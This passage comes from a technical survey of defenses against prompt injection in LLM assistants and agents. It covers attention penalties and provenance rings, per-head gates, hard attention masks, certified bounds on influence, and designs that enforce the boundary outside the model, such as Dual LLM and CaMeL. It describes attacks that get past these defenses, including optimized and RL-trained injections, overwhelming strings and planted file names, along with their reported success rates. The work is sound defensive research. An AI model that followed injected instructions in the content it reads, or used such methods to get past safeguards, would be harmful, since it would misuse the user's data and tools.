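If every raw score lies between −*c* and *c*, then *T* is at least *n_t* e^(−c) and *U* is at most *n_u* e^(c−δ), where *n_t* and *n_u* are the numbers of trusted and untrusted tokens. The ratio of untrusted to trusted attention is therefore at most

(n_u / n_t) · e^(2c−δ)

This formula and the figures derived from it are original calculations rather than published results, though a published theorem about attention rests on a similar limit. With *c* = 5 and δ = 20, the ratio is at most 0.000045 if the two texts are equally long. If the only trusted text is a 20-token request, a 400-token email gets at most 0.0009 times as much attention as the request, and a 20,000-token email, which is 1,000 times longer than the request, gets at most 0.045 times as much. Without the penalty, the limit for the 400-token email would be about 440,000,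 so the email could take nearly all the attention.

The untrusted share also bounds how far the email can move the first layer's attention output. If no value vector is longer than *M*, replacing the whole email can move that output by at most 2*M* times the largest possible untrusted share. For *M* = 10, this bound is about 0.02 for the 400-token email and 0.87 for the 20,000-token one. The application also has to cap the email's length, because a sender can raise the bound by writing a longer email.

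Two problems keep this from protecting the whole model. The first is the assumption about raw scores, which depend partly on what the attacker writes. The normalized hidden states in the earlier example have a length of 64. If the query and key matrices have a gain of 1 and each head works with 128 numbers, a score can reach 64 × 64 / √128, or about 362. A proof would then have to use *c* = 362, and δ would have to be about 734 to bring the ratio down to 0.000045. Scores on ordinary text are much closer together, so a penalty that large would make the untrusted weights round to zero in the usual 16-bit and 32-bit formats, and the model could no longer read the email at all.

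The second problem is that the email can affect later layers indirectly. Trusted tokens that come after the email pick up a little of its content in the first layer, and later layers attend to those tokens without a penalty. This small shift may grow, because there is no useful limit on how much attention can amplify it. The attack can also spread through the model's own output, which most designs treat as trusted. If a summary repeats a sentence from the email, the model attends to that copy without a penalty.

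### Theorems about a single layer

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, used the same split to study how far a prompt can steer a model. They divided the input into fixed tokens and *k* tokens that someone controls. At a fixed position *i*, the controlled tokens contribute a vector no longer than

k e^α / (g_i + k e^α) · σ_v M_u

Here α is an upper limit on the score between a fixed and a controlled token, and *g_i* is the sum of the exponentiated scores among the fixed tokens. σ_v is the gain of the value matrix, and *M_u* is the length of the longest controlled vector. The fraction is the largest share of attention the controlled tokens can take. If there are 20 fixed tokens whose scores are all 0, *g_i* is 20. If α is 5, a single controlled token could then take up to 88% of the attention. A penalty δ replaces e^α with e^(α−δ), so a penalty of 20 would cut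 that share to about 0.0000015%.

The Self-Attention Control Theorem shows that a limited number of controlled tokens cannot steer a self-attention layer to some outputs. To produce a chosen output, the controlled tokens have to cancel any part of the fixed tokens' contribution that points in another direction. If that part is longer than *k* e^α σ_v M_u / *g_i* at any fixed position, no choice of *k* controlled tokens can cancel it. The threshold is proportional to *k*, so longer text can reach more outputs. The theorem covers one attention layer, not a complete model.

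Complete models were easy to steer. Bhargava and colleagues searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that, when placed before a Wikipedia passage, would make a chosen word the model's top prediction for the next word. They tested three models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, none of which had a defense. They succeeded in more than 97% of cases when the target was the passage's true next word, and in at least 85% when it was one of the 75 words the model had ranked most likely without the prompt. When they drew targets evenly from the whole ranking, they succeeded 46% of the time on Falcon-7B. A better search could only raise these rates.

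In *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025) study fixed strings that take so much attention that other text can't change the model's output. They call a model overwhelmed by a string if it produces the same next token whatever further text, up to a given length, comes between that string and a fixed final token. This is noninterference for a single next-token choice. Their program bounds the share of attention that the free text can take, converts that bound into a limit on how far any token's score can move, and checks whether the limit is less than half the margin between the top two scores.

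The program found such proofs, but only in a very restricted setting. The model had one layer and represented each token with 512 numbers, and the fixed strings had up to 500 tokens. The free text could only be a reordering of one short quotation, from *Hamlet* or *The Old Man and the Sea*. One string that worked was "what is it" repeated many times. A more general version of the algorithm allows arbitrary free text, but the experiments did not use it. Stambler and colleagues write that the bounds are too loose to be useful for models with several layers.

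They also point out that overwhelming strings could jailbreak a model by making it ignore part of its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). The email assistant has the same weakness because the sender can write far more text than the user.

### Provenance-Aware Transformers

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, built the penalty into existing language models. The application assigns every token to one of four rings:

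- Ring 0 is the operator's system prompt.
- Ring 1 is text the model has generated itself.
- Ring 2 is the user's input and any other content the application trusts.
- Ring 3 is untrusted content from outside.

The model adds a learned vector for each token's ring to that token's embedding. It also adds a number from a four-by-four table, shared by all layers and heads, to every attention score. The entries for Ring 1 and Ring 2 tokens attending to Ring 3 tokens start at −δ, and all other entries start at zero. Ring 2 needs the penalty too, because a trusted token that attends to untrusted text could pass on that text's influence. Ring 0 does not, because the system prompt comes first and cannot attend to later text.

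Training has two stages. The first trains the model on ordinary tasks with the ring components in place. The second uses about 60,000 examples, 24,000 of which contain an injected instruction that the model should ignore. The table gives attack success rates for LLaMA-3-8B. The middle column shows results for a model with the same alignment training but without the ring components.

| Test | No defense | Training only | Provenance-Aware |
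|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, the same kind of injection as in training | 32.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| PI-Attack, text classification | 21.3% | 2.3% | 0.03% |
| DataSentinel, text classification | 24.1% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Math-Tutor, mathematics problems | 17.2% | 0.3% | 0% |
| GCG, white-box attack | 50.7% | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| NeuExe, white-box attack | 48.4% | 19.7% | 1.6% |

In the white-box attacks, the attacker knew the model's weights and spent 2,000 optimization steps on text meant to work across many examples. Training alone accounted for most of the improvement against GCG, while the ring components made a large difference against NeuExe. For NeuExe, the paper's running text gives slightly different figures, a fall from 47.8% to 0.9%. The percentages imply that the zero on DataSentinel comes from only 58 attacks, so the true rate could be as high as about 5%.

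The finished model resists injected instructions mainly because of the penalty. When Zhang and colleagues set the table of attention adjustments to zero after training, attacks succeeded 68% to 90% of the time across the four test sets, far more often than against the undefended model. This is probably because the model never had to learn to ignore injected instructions, since the penalty already limited its attention to them during training.

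An attacker can offset a finite penalty by raising a token's raw score. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call the penalty an architectural guarantee, arguing that optimizing the wording cannot help an attacker because it cannot change a token's ring. They do not publish δ, and training adjusts the whole table afterwards, so the formula above cannot be used to calculate a limit for these models. Some attacks still succeed, so whatever limit exists is not a privilege boundary.

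### Labels that already identify the attack

These results also depend on who decides what belongs in Ring 3. To make a training example, Zhang and colleagues took a harmless document, labelled it Ring 2 and injected an instruction at a random place. They labelled only that instruction Ring 3. The model could therefore read the useful text normally while the penalty hid the attack.

A real application cannot label an email this way. It can mark the whole email as external, but it cannot identify which sentence is the attack. If it could do that, deleting the sentence would be enough, and the model would not need to change.

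The SEP test set comes from the same source as the training data and has the same kind of labels. In a separate jailbreak test, Zhang and colleagues put the jailbreak in Ring 3 and the legitimate task in other rings, and its success rate fell to 0% on all three models tested. They do not specify which tokens were in Ring 3 for the other three injection test sets. If only the injected text was there again, a success rate near zero would be expected, because the model could hardly attend to the attack.

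Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the model can still summarize an email that is entirely in Ring 3. They measured usefulness only with AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general requests that does not test how well a model reads untrusted documents. After a correction for length, a judge model preferred the defended LLaMA's answers to the original's 48.8% of the time, so performance on ordinary requests was about the same.

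Zhang and colleagues concede that their method suppresses legitimate content in Ring 3 as much as it suppresses an attack. They suggest dividing retrieved documents into trusted and untrusted rings. That could work for a company's own handbook, but an email from a stranger would remain untrusted even when the user wants a summary of it.

It is hard to limit attention to an untrusted email without losing the facts needed to summarize it. If the email gets 0.0009 times as much attention as the request, so do those facts. Later layers could learn to amplify the weakened signal, but they might then amplify an injected instruction as well.

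### Separate limits for each attention head

Different attention heads do different jobs, so a defense might limit how much the heads that follow instructions attend to untrusted tokens and leave the other heads free to read them. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained such a defense in *Heads of Security*. Each head learns a factor between 0 and 1 and multiplies the attention weights of untrusted tokens by it before all the weights are rescaled to add up to one. A factor of 0.1 is equivalent to subtracting a penalty of about 2.3 from a token's attention score. The defense adds only 46,080 parameters to Llama-3.3-70B and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

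The tests with tools used realistic labels. Nearly all of them treated everything a tool returned as untrusted, including the useful parts. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks, Llama's attack success rate fell from 23.1% to 0.9%, while the share of tasks it completed without an attack rose from 53.7% to 58.5%. On the AgentDyn benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 18.5% to 1.4%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 33.7% to 18.3%.

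The model stays useful because some heads can still read the email. Most heads learned to shift attention away from untrusted text, but a minority shifted toward it. Shilov and colleagues also tried suppressing untrusted text equally in every head and concluded that the differences between heads matter. These differences also leave the model open to attack, since a head that can read the email's facts can also read its instructions. The share formula gives no useful limit for a head with little or no penalty.

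Stronger attacks sometimes got through. Shilov and colleagues trained language models to rewrite injections, rewarding them when the injections succeeded. The best attacker succeeded 97% of the time against the undefended GPT-OSS-20B and 85% against SecAlign, which trains a model to prefer the user's instructions to injected ones. It succeeded 10% of the time against the attention gates, and 1% against the gates on Llama. An attacker trained against the gates on GPT-OSS did worse than one trained against SecAlign, probably because it succeeded too rarely to learn much. A better-trained attacker might therefore succeed more often.

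A different attack with access to the weights needed roughly three times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate against the gates as against the undefended model. Shilov and colleagues state that no finite set of tests can establish security.

### Marking data without restricting it

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) labels tokens as instructions or data in a way the model can see, but leaves attention unrestricted. It divides the numbers in each data token's embedding into pairs and rotates every pair by 90 degrees, so (3, 4) becomes (−4, 3). The same word therefore has different embeddings in instructions and documents. The model then trains on ordinary instructions paired with data, with no examples of attacks.

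Zverev and colleagues tested models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They measured how well each model separated instructions from data by placing an extra instruction in one or the other and checking whether the model followed it only when it was among the instructions. ASIDE raised the separation score by 12 to 44 percentage points compared with ordinary training. Average attack success rates fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of injected text, and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another.

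ASIDE's rotation preserves lengths, so the distance between two emails' embeddings is the same as before. The method therefore puts no upper limit on an email's influence. Its improvement comes entirely from how the model learns to treat the marked text.

ASIDE may also transfer poorly to agents. When Shilov and colleagues applied it to GPT-OSS-20B, the model largely lost the ability to call tools. It completed about 10% of tasks on AgentDojo and almost none on three other benchmarks. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the team tried several ways of adapting the method and three of its members co-wrote the original ASIDE paper. The team suspects that full retraining on a narrow set of single-turn examples caused similar failures on other tasks.

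### Hard masks and exact zero influence

An infinite penalty on an untrusted token's raw score gives the token an attention weight of exactly zero, however high the score, because e^(−∞) is 0. Models already use this kind of mask to keep tokens from attending to later text.

The direction of the mask determines what it protects against. *Can AI Keep a Secret?* (2025) gives every token a trust level and lets a position attend only to tokens at or below its own level. If a higher number means more trust, this keeps untrusted positions from reading secrets but lets trusted positions read untrusted text. Protecting against prompt injection requires the reverse, a mask that keeps trusted positions from reading untrusted text.

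Russinovich (2026), in *What the Model Cannot See*, blocks attention in the right direction: in every layer and head, no token outside a marked span can attend to a token inside it. The proof is by induction over layers. Before the first layer, the vectors outside the span do not depend on its content. If they do not depend on it before a given layer, they do not depend on it after that layer either, because the mask blocks the only path by which the content could reach them. Replacing the span with other text of the same length therefore leaves every hidden state outside it exactly the same.

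This is noninterference, which holds at any depth and doesn't require a bound on gain or margin. Russinovich checked it on ten models with 0.5 to 120 billion parameters, and the hidden states outside the span matched bit for bit. Russinovich also asked the models about eight facts that appeared only inside a marked span. They recovered all eight without the mask and none with it.

The guarantee has several conditions:

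- **Length.** The number of tokens in the span can still affect the result, so an attacker could send a signal through it. Padding every span to a fixed length closes this channel.
- **Other paths.** Some models combine attention with recurrent layers, which carry a state from token to token. The program has to recompute that state as if the span were absent.
- **Saved computations.** Systems often store hidden states and reuse them for later requests. If the model computed them while the span was visible, they may already contain its influence.
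- **Exact arithmetic.** The same input must always produce the same bits, whichever other requests the computer processes at the same time. The largest model needed a change to how it ran its specialized subnetworks.
- **Markers.** The untrusted text must not be able to end its own span by imitating the closing marker.

Russinovich also warns against replacing the mask with a model trained to imitate it, because such a model only approximates zero influence.

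A masked and padded email can't change the email assistant's forwarding decision, but the assistant can't summarize it either. Russinovich recommends the mask only where the model should not use the content at all. An application could run the model twice, once with the email masked, to choose any tool calls, and once with it visible, to write the summary. The sender could then influence only the summary, provided that the application ignores every tool call from the second run.

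## Whether a bound on influence can amount to a privilege boundary

A hard mask stops an email from influencing a model's forwarding decision, but it also makes the email useless for that decision. A bound above zero would let the model use some of the text while limiting what an attacker could gain from it. However, an attacker can write anything that a legitimate sender can, so the bound must allow an attacker at least as much influence as ordinary emails need.

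### What ordinary documents require

Suppose the user asks the assistant to forward invoices to an accountant and leave everything else alone. For an invoice, "forward" should win by 2.0, and for a brochure it should lose by 2.0. Replacing one email with the other must therefore change the gap between the two scores by 4. In general, if two ordinary documents at a distance *d* must move a score by *M*, the definition of gain gives

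L ≥ M / d

If the emails differ in one token ("invoice" instead of "brochure") and their distance is 1, the gain from the email to the gap is at least 4. The brochure's margin of 2.0 then gives a certified radius of at most 0.5, which is too small to cover a one-token swap. A better architecture or a tighter proof can't avoid this, because an attacker who wants an email forwarded only has to make it look like an invoice, and any true bound has to allow for that.

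The same network also handles requests for which the email should not affect the forwarding decision. If one gain has to cover all requests, it must be at least 4 for "summarize this email" too. The bound would then allow a rewrite of all 400 tokens, a distance of 20, to move the gap by up to 80, although the correct change is zero. Interval methods avoid this problem by calculating a bound for each request separately. That bound could be small for "summarize this email", where the forwarding decision need not depend on the text, but a mask would also work there and would limit the change to exactly zero.

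### Influence is not authority

Many legitimate actions depend on text from outside. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method for agents, gives the example of a tool that replies "to confirm, enter the code sent to your inbox". An agent that ignored every such instruction would fail at ordinary tasks. *AttriGuard* (2026) describes the usual case, in which the user's request is the main cause of an action and untrusted text supplies evidence and details. Its defense tests whether the agent would still propose a tool call if the outside text had less control.

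Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, tested whether the amount of influence reveals an attack. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to transfer money to Alice. Her account number comes either from the user or from a legitimate banking tool, and the transfer is identical in both cases. They deleted each source in turn to measure how much it supported the action, then compared the user's support with the outside text's. Moving the required detail from the user to the tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 matched cases, with both scoring models. On average, the score shifted more from this harmless change than from an unauthorized change to the action, such as sending the money to Mallory instead of Alice.

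Unauthorized actions scored worse overall, so the scores still contained some information about attacks. But a threshold high enough to avoid every false alarm missed most of the unauthorized actions. In the same study, AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorized actions and 36.3% of matching unauthorized ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

The problem also arises in tasks not designed for the experiment. Among 29 privileged decisions in harmless benchmark tasks, the user's request had the most influence in 75% of relevant cases when the user supplied the necessary detail, but in only 17% when the agent had to look it up.

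A cap on the total influence of outside text would therefore block the transfer to Alice as readily as the one to Mallory. To block only the transfer to Mallory, the cap has to limit how outside text affects the choice of recipient, but not how it affects the account number.

### The best case for a bound

The most promising design would tightly limit an email's effect on outputs that authorize actions and loosely limit its effect on everything else. Suppose the email can move the gap between "forward" and "do not forward" by at most 1.5 from the value set by the user's request, while its effect on the words of the summary is unrestricted. If the request is "summarize this email", "forward" starts 2.0 behind, and no email can close the gap. If the request is "forward anything urgent to my deputy", "forward" might start only 0.5 behind, so an urgent email could change the decision. Unlike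 a mask, this design would let the user's wording determine how much the email can influence the decision.

This design requires the limit to apply only to tokens labelled as untrusted, because otherwise it would restrict the user too. It also requires the model to put every request that delegates nothing at least 1.5 behind. The model would have to learn to do this, but the attacker could not interfere, because that starting value would depend only on trusted text.

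Nobody appears to have built a language model with such a pair of limits. The closest proven example is an image classifier. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, certify only against mistakes that matter, such as classifying a malignant tumor as benign. They use the smoothing formula but compare the winning class with the most likely *dangerous* class instead of the runner-up:

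R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_top) − Φ⁻¹(p_dangerous))

Suppose that, with σ = 0.5, the top class gets 60% of the votes, a harmless alternative 35% and the dangerous class 1%. The ordinary certified radius is 0.16. The radius within which no attack can produce the dangerous answer is 0.64, four times as large.

Training for this objective also helped. When one particular confusion between two CIFAR-10 classes counted as dangerous, Xin and colleagues certified 92.4% of the relevant images at radius 0.5, compared with 58.0% for the best method that treated all mistakes equally. Overall accuracy was similar. On photographs of skin lesions, they certified 34.4%, compared with 21.7% for the next best method. So training can protect some outputs more strongly than others without giving up accuracy, but the guarantee again covers only small changes to an image.

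*ReplayLens* (2026) applies the margin formula to changes in an agent's stored state. The paper does not estimate margins or distances for any deployed model, so no one has yet used the formula to certify anything about agents.

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, do act on influence at privileged tool calls, but they measure it instead of bounding it. When an untrusted passage supports a proposed call more than the user's request does, another model rewrites the passage to remove any instructions, and the agent decides again. They prove that an attack on an episode of *T* steps succeeds with probability at most

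T · N · exp(−(β + γ))

where *N* is the number of malicious actions available. With ten steps, five such actions and β + γ = 10, the limit is 0.2%. The mathematics is straightforward, but the assumptions do most of the work. β is the smallest lead that the correct action has over any malicious one, on a logarithmic scale, when the untrusted text is absent. γ is the smallest amount by which the rewritten text favors the correct action. Assuming that γ is positive for every attack means assuming that the rewriting always works.

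### Letting untrusted text refuse but not permit

A gain limits movement in both directions, although only one is dangerous. If an email persuades the assistant not to forward the mailbox, the user may be annoyed, but no data leaks. *Pincer* (Rathee, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) uses this asymmetry to control which files and other resources a coding agent may open. A second model, isolated from the agent, votes several times on each request. One vote uses only the user's words and sanitized records of past access. Another also uses the contents of the file and the agent's stated reason. The agent gets access only if every vote is positive.

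The untrusted contents can therefore block a request but can never cause approval of one that the first vote would have refused. Rathee and colleagues call this grant integrity, and the proof takes one line because approval requires both votes. The guarantee holds even though nothing limits how far the contents can move the second vote.

In the first vote, the voting model still has to interpret a request from an agent that an attacker may control. Even a file name can mislead it. For example, an attacker could add a file called "taxreturn2025-corrected.txt" to a shared project and wait for the user to ask about taxes. Pincer therefore replaces every part of a file path with a random code, so the voting model can recognize when two files are in the same folder but cannot read their names. This removes the attacker's wording from the first vote, though the model may still approve something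 by mistake.

### Energy limits information only when there is noise

Several of the methods in earlier sections limit the energy of a perturbation. This restricts how far the hidden state moves, but not how much information that movement can carry. If a layer divides every number by 1,000, the energy falls by a factor of a million, yet a later layer can multiply by 1,000 and recover the message. Computers store a fixed number of significant digits at almost any scale, so the division loses little precision. Rounding removes some detail when a small number is added to a much larger one, but it is predictable, and an attacker can look for changes that survive it.

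Random noise is different. According to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, *n* coordinates with Gaussian noise can carry at most

(n/2) · log₂(1 + S)

bits, where *S* is the ratio of signal energy to noise energy. For a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates and a ratio of only 0.01, this is about 29 bits, enough to select one of 700 million messages. A decision to forward the mailbox needs one bit.

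The message gets through because many weak signals add up. If the attacker moves each of 4,096 coordinates by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, the total movement along the direction of that change is 0.1 × √4,096 = 6.4 standard deviations. A later layer that measured this direction could detect whether the signal was present with an error rate below 0.1%.

To reduce the capacity to one bit, the ratio would have to fall to about 0.0003. Even that would not protect the mailbox, because the smoothing formula would still allow an attack to raise the chance of forwarding from 1% to about 12.5%. These figures are all for one position, and a 400-token email has 400 positions.

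Ordinary language models don't add noise to their hidden states. They may choose the next token at random, but only after computing the scores. Without noise in the hidden states, an energy limit does not usefully limit information. Adding noise would amount to randomized smoothing, and the noise would have to mask the email's influence on the decision without masking the user's request.

### The inseparability theorem

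Three papers from 2026 argue for more general limits on what models or filters can guarantee. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the fact that a model looks up the same vector for a word whoever wrote it. They define a security property called Semantic-Faithful Control. Let *s* be the trusted instructions, *u* and *u′* two untrusted texts with the same meaning, and *C* the model's probabilities for control decisions, such as refusing a request, authorizing a tool or writing to memory. The property requires that

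C(s, u) = C(s, u′)

for every such pair. The meaning of an email may affect the decision, but its spelling, its encoding or a string of nonsense at the end may not.

Semantic-Faithful Control is not a privilege boundary. An assistant that forwards the mailbox whenever an email asks for it, in any wording, has this property. Noninterference for the decision implies Semantic-Faithful Control, because a decision that is the same for every email is also the same for two emails with the same meaning.

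The argument that no model of the usual kind can guarantee the property has three parts. The first concerns recognizing where text came from. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate for telling them apart from a hidden state is

½(1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of hidden states and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. With a TV of 0.98, the error rate would be 1%. Some error is certain for single-token embeddings, because strangers and users share words. Pant and colleagues assume that the distributions also overlap for hidden states deeper in the model, which reflect position and context as well.

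They support this assumption with measurements of a different statistic, maximum mean discrepancy, on Llama 3.1. It was 0.61 at the embedding layer, rose to 0.91 at layer 8 and fell to 0.76 at layer 31. These values show that the two distributions differ but not that they overlap, since even distributions with no overlap can have a small discrepancy. Von Strauss's finding that different prompts almost always produce different final states also counts against relying on overlap in those states.

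The second part of the argument is that untrusted text enters the computation of the decision through attention. This is true of any model that uses the text, but the effect may be too small to change the decision.

The third part, about training, is correct. A single meaning has infinitely many possible encodings, and training covers only finitely many. Two models can behave identically on every training example and differently on the next one, so good behavior in training cannot guarantee good behavior everywhere.

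The next step in the proof does not follow. It goes from the premise that the defense "cannot guarantee" the right decision for an encoding *u** outside the training set to the conclusion that the required equality "fails" for *u**. The equality could still hold there without a guarantee. Similarly, checking that 2*n* is even for the first hundred values of *n* does not prove that it is always even, but it is, and a line of algebra proves it.

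For neural networks, certificates replace that line of algebra. They are computed from the trained weights, so they can cover far more inputs than the training set does. *WARP* (2026) corrects a text classifier on a finite set of examples, then proves that its decision is stable in a ball of infinitely many points around each example's internal representation. The radius is again computed from the margin and the gain, but the gain covers only the layers after that representation.

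Other certificates apply directly to text. Brau and colleagues describe a method that bounds a network's gain per insertion, deletion or replacement, so its certified radius is counted in edits. For a 400-token email and a vocabulary of 50,000, a certificate for one edit would cover about 40 million different texts.

Neither kind of certificate covers every way of expressing a meaning, so neither achieves Semantic-Faithful Control for a language model. But they show that a proof can cover infinitely many inputs even when training is finite. The theorem excludes such certificates by assuming that *only* finite training enforces the property, so it shows only that training alone offers no guarantee.

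The theorem also does not cover separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, hard attention masks, or permission checks outside the model. Pant and colleagues add that it would not apply to a label that an attacker cannot forge, and they name the rotated embeddings of ASIDE as an early example. Those labels are hard to forge, but ASIDE reduced successful injections without stopping them, since a model can encode where an instruction came from and still follow it.

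Pant and colleagues also tried five kinds of attack on Llama 3.1 and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Both models refused all five. The attacks changed the length and wording of the refusals, but the researchers acknowledge that this does not strictly violate Semantic-Faithful Control. Earlier research on optimized nonsense suffixes gives better evidence of violations, because these suffixes can turn a refusal into compliance without adding any meaning. Those attacks establish that the tested models lack the property, but they don't establish that every possible model must lack it.

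### The Defense Trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a filter *D* that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. A function *f* assigns every prompt a harm score, and prompts with a score below a threshold τ are safe. They prove that no filter can have all three of these properties:

- **Continuity:** a small change to the prompt causes only a small change to the rewritten prompt.
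- **Utility:** the filter leaves every safe prompt exactly as it was.
- **Completeness:** every rewritten prompt is safe.

The proof assumes that the space of prompts is connected (all in one piece) and contains both safe and unsafe prompts.

To see why, suppose prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1, each prompt's harm score equals its position, and the threshold is 0.5. The filter must leave prompts below the threshold unchanged, including those at 0.4, 0.49 and 0.4999. By continuity, it must also leave the prompt at 0.5 unchanged, but 0.5 is not below the threshold. The full theorem extends this argument to any connected space. The researchers verified their theory, about 360 theorems, in the proof checker Lean, so the mathematics is sound. It is still unclear how well the theory's assumptions describe real prompts and filters.

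The guaranteed failure is also very small, because the prompt that gets through is exactly at the threshold. If behavior at that level is harmless, so is the failure. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend choosing a threshold at which behavior is harmless.

A Lipschitz bound on the harm score also guarantees a minimum size for the band of prompts that score just below the threshold, between τ − ε and τ. If the score has a gain of at most *L*, the band on a line is at least ε/(2*L*) wide. For ε = 0.1, the minimum width is 0.05 with *L* = 1 and 0.5 with *L* = 0.1. A lower gain increases this minimum because the score changes more slowly, so a prompt must move farther to cross the band. In *n* dimensions, reducing the gain by a factor of ten multiplies the guaranteed minimum volume by 10ⁿ.

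This isn't a reason to avoid small gains, because prompts in the band below τ are safe and the filter correctly allows them. Smoothness protects these prompts too. A prompt 0.1 below the threshold stays safe within a distance of 0.1/*L*, so the certified radius grows as fast as the band. But smoothness also makes unsafe regions larger. If a prompt is 0.1 above the threshold, every prompt within 0.1/*L* of it is unsafe, which gives an attacker a bigger target.

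A stronger theorem shows that some clearly unsafe prompts must remain unsafe after filtering, but only if the harm score rises steeply enough near the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues tested it on 82 groups of prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo, arranged on a grid, using two filters that were not serious attempts at defense. The first filter changed nothing, so all 66 unsafe groups stayed unsafe. The second moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction that reduces harm. The theorem predicted that three specific groups would remain unsafe, and they did, along with 65 others.

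The same experiments included discontinuous filters, to which the theorem does not apply. One that could move a prompt by up to eight grid cells left no group unsafe. This shows how much the theorem's conclusion depends on continuity, although such a filter must first identify the safe cells, which is the difficult part in practice.

Real filters are often discontinuous. A filter can replace every email it considers suspicious with "This message was withheld", even if changing one word would have let the email through. Text is also made of separate tokens, so there is no continuous path from one email to another. For a finite set of prompts, Bhatt and colleagues prove only that a complete filter that preserves safe prompts must turn two different prompts into the same one. The withheld-message filter does this, and little is lost if the application keeps a copy of the original.

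The theorem also does not cover retrained models, checks on the model's output, or human review, and it does not apply if the model already has no unsafe prompts. A successful bound on the email's influence would mean that no prompt is unsafe with respect to the forwarding decision, so the theorem does not rule out such a bound.

### Is learned separation always forgeable?

In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) consider systems that put trusted instructions and untrusted content into one stream of tokens and rely on learned behavior to tell the two apart. They state a theorem that any such separation is forgeable, meaning that some attacker-written text will, "with non-zero probability", make the system treat it as a trusted instruction.

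According to the proof sketch, learned classifiers are "forgeable by construction" because they judge text by its content, which the attacker controls, so the attacker can cross the classifier's boundary. But this assumes that a successful forgery exists, which is what the theorem was supposed to prove. A classifier that has learned to label everything as data is a counterexample to the theorem as stated, because it cannot be fooled into accepting a command. Such a classifier is useless, since it also rejects the user's commands, so a correct proof would need a condition about usefulness, like the one that gives the lower bound on gain.

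"Non-zero probability" is also too weak to say much about security. A model that picks its tokens at random can make any tool call with some probability, even without an attack. Or suppose trusted instructions carry a secret 128-bit code and a filter has learned to check it perfectly. An attacker can still guess the code with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so the separation counts as forgeable. Real learned filters are much less reliable than this, but the theorem doesn't show that, and tests would have to.

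If an attacker can produce exactly the same token sequence as a trusted user, nothing that depends only on those tokens can distinguish the two. This could happen if an application marks the user's words with ordinary text such as "User:" and an email contains the same marker. Applications can prevent exact copies by reserving special tokens as markers and removing them from incoming text, but whether the model respects the markers still depends on its training.

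Bhattarai and Vu argue that a security guarantee requires a trusted component outside the model to attach and verify the label on each piece of text, and that text labelled as data must be unable to trigger operations reserved for commands. ASIDE's results show that the label alone does not meet the second requirement. Bhattarai and Vu do not claim that attackers will break every system without such a guarantee, or that training is useless.

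The narrower claim also applies to bounds, so a useful limit needs labels from the application. But an application with reliable labels can also use them to withhold permission directly. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* includes a machine-checked proof that this defense works however the model behaves, provided the system revokes every tool that an injection could misuse as soon as the model first reads untrusted text, and never restores them. The proof covers injections that make a single tool call on a schedule fixed in advance, and it requires no limit on how far the text moves the hidden states.

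## Enforcing the boundary outside the model

Revoking a model's tools once it has read untrusted text keeps the mailbox safe, but the assistant can then do nothing else that needs those tools. Less drastic designs also assume the worst case, that the email's author can move the hidden states of any model that reads it to any value. Some of these designs keep the email away from the model that chooses actions, some check each action in ordinary code before it runs, and many do both.

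### A reader with no tools

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the assistant between two models. A privileged model has access to tools and reads only trusted text. Untrusted text goes to a quarantined model that has no tools.

When the user asks for a summary, the software stores the email under a name such as EMAIL_1. The privileged model sees only that name. It asks the quarantined model to summarize EMAIL_1, and the software stores the result as SUMMARY_1. The privileged model then tells the software to display SUMMARY_1. An injected instruction may take over the quarantined model completely, but that model can only produce text. The forwarding decision depends only on the user's request, so it satisfies noninterference.

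This protects the choice of action but not the data that goes into it. Suppose the user asks the assistant to message Bob, and the assistant has to find Bob's address in a chat channel. Someone who can post in the channel can't add an action, but they can plant their own address. Willison acknowledged this kind of flaw when he welcomed CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind that addresses it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL works:

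1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, before any model reads the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. Where the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model like a function.
3. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
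4. Before each tool call, a policy written in code inspects the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

If the user wants invoices forwarded to an accountant at a given address, the program checks whether the email is an invoice and forwards it if so. The email can affect the result of that check, but it can't add a step or change the address. If the program took the address from the email instead, the address's tag would show that source and the policy could deny the call.

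CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues added a check of the whole program before it starts. This check can enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before a certain step. When the check fails, the privileged model gets an example of the violation and can repair its plan.

### Labels that follow the data

In FIDES, a Microsoft system, the model chooses one step at a time instead of following a program written in advance, and the software tracks what each choice could have depended on. Every piece of data has two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). Combined data is trusted only if all its sources are, and only people who may read every source may read it. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan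 may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text made from both.

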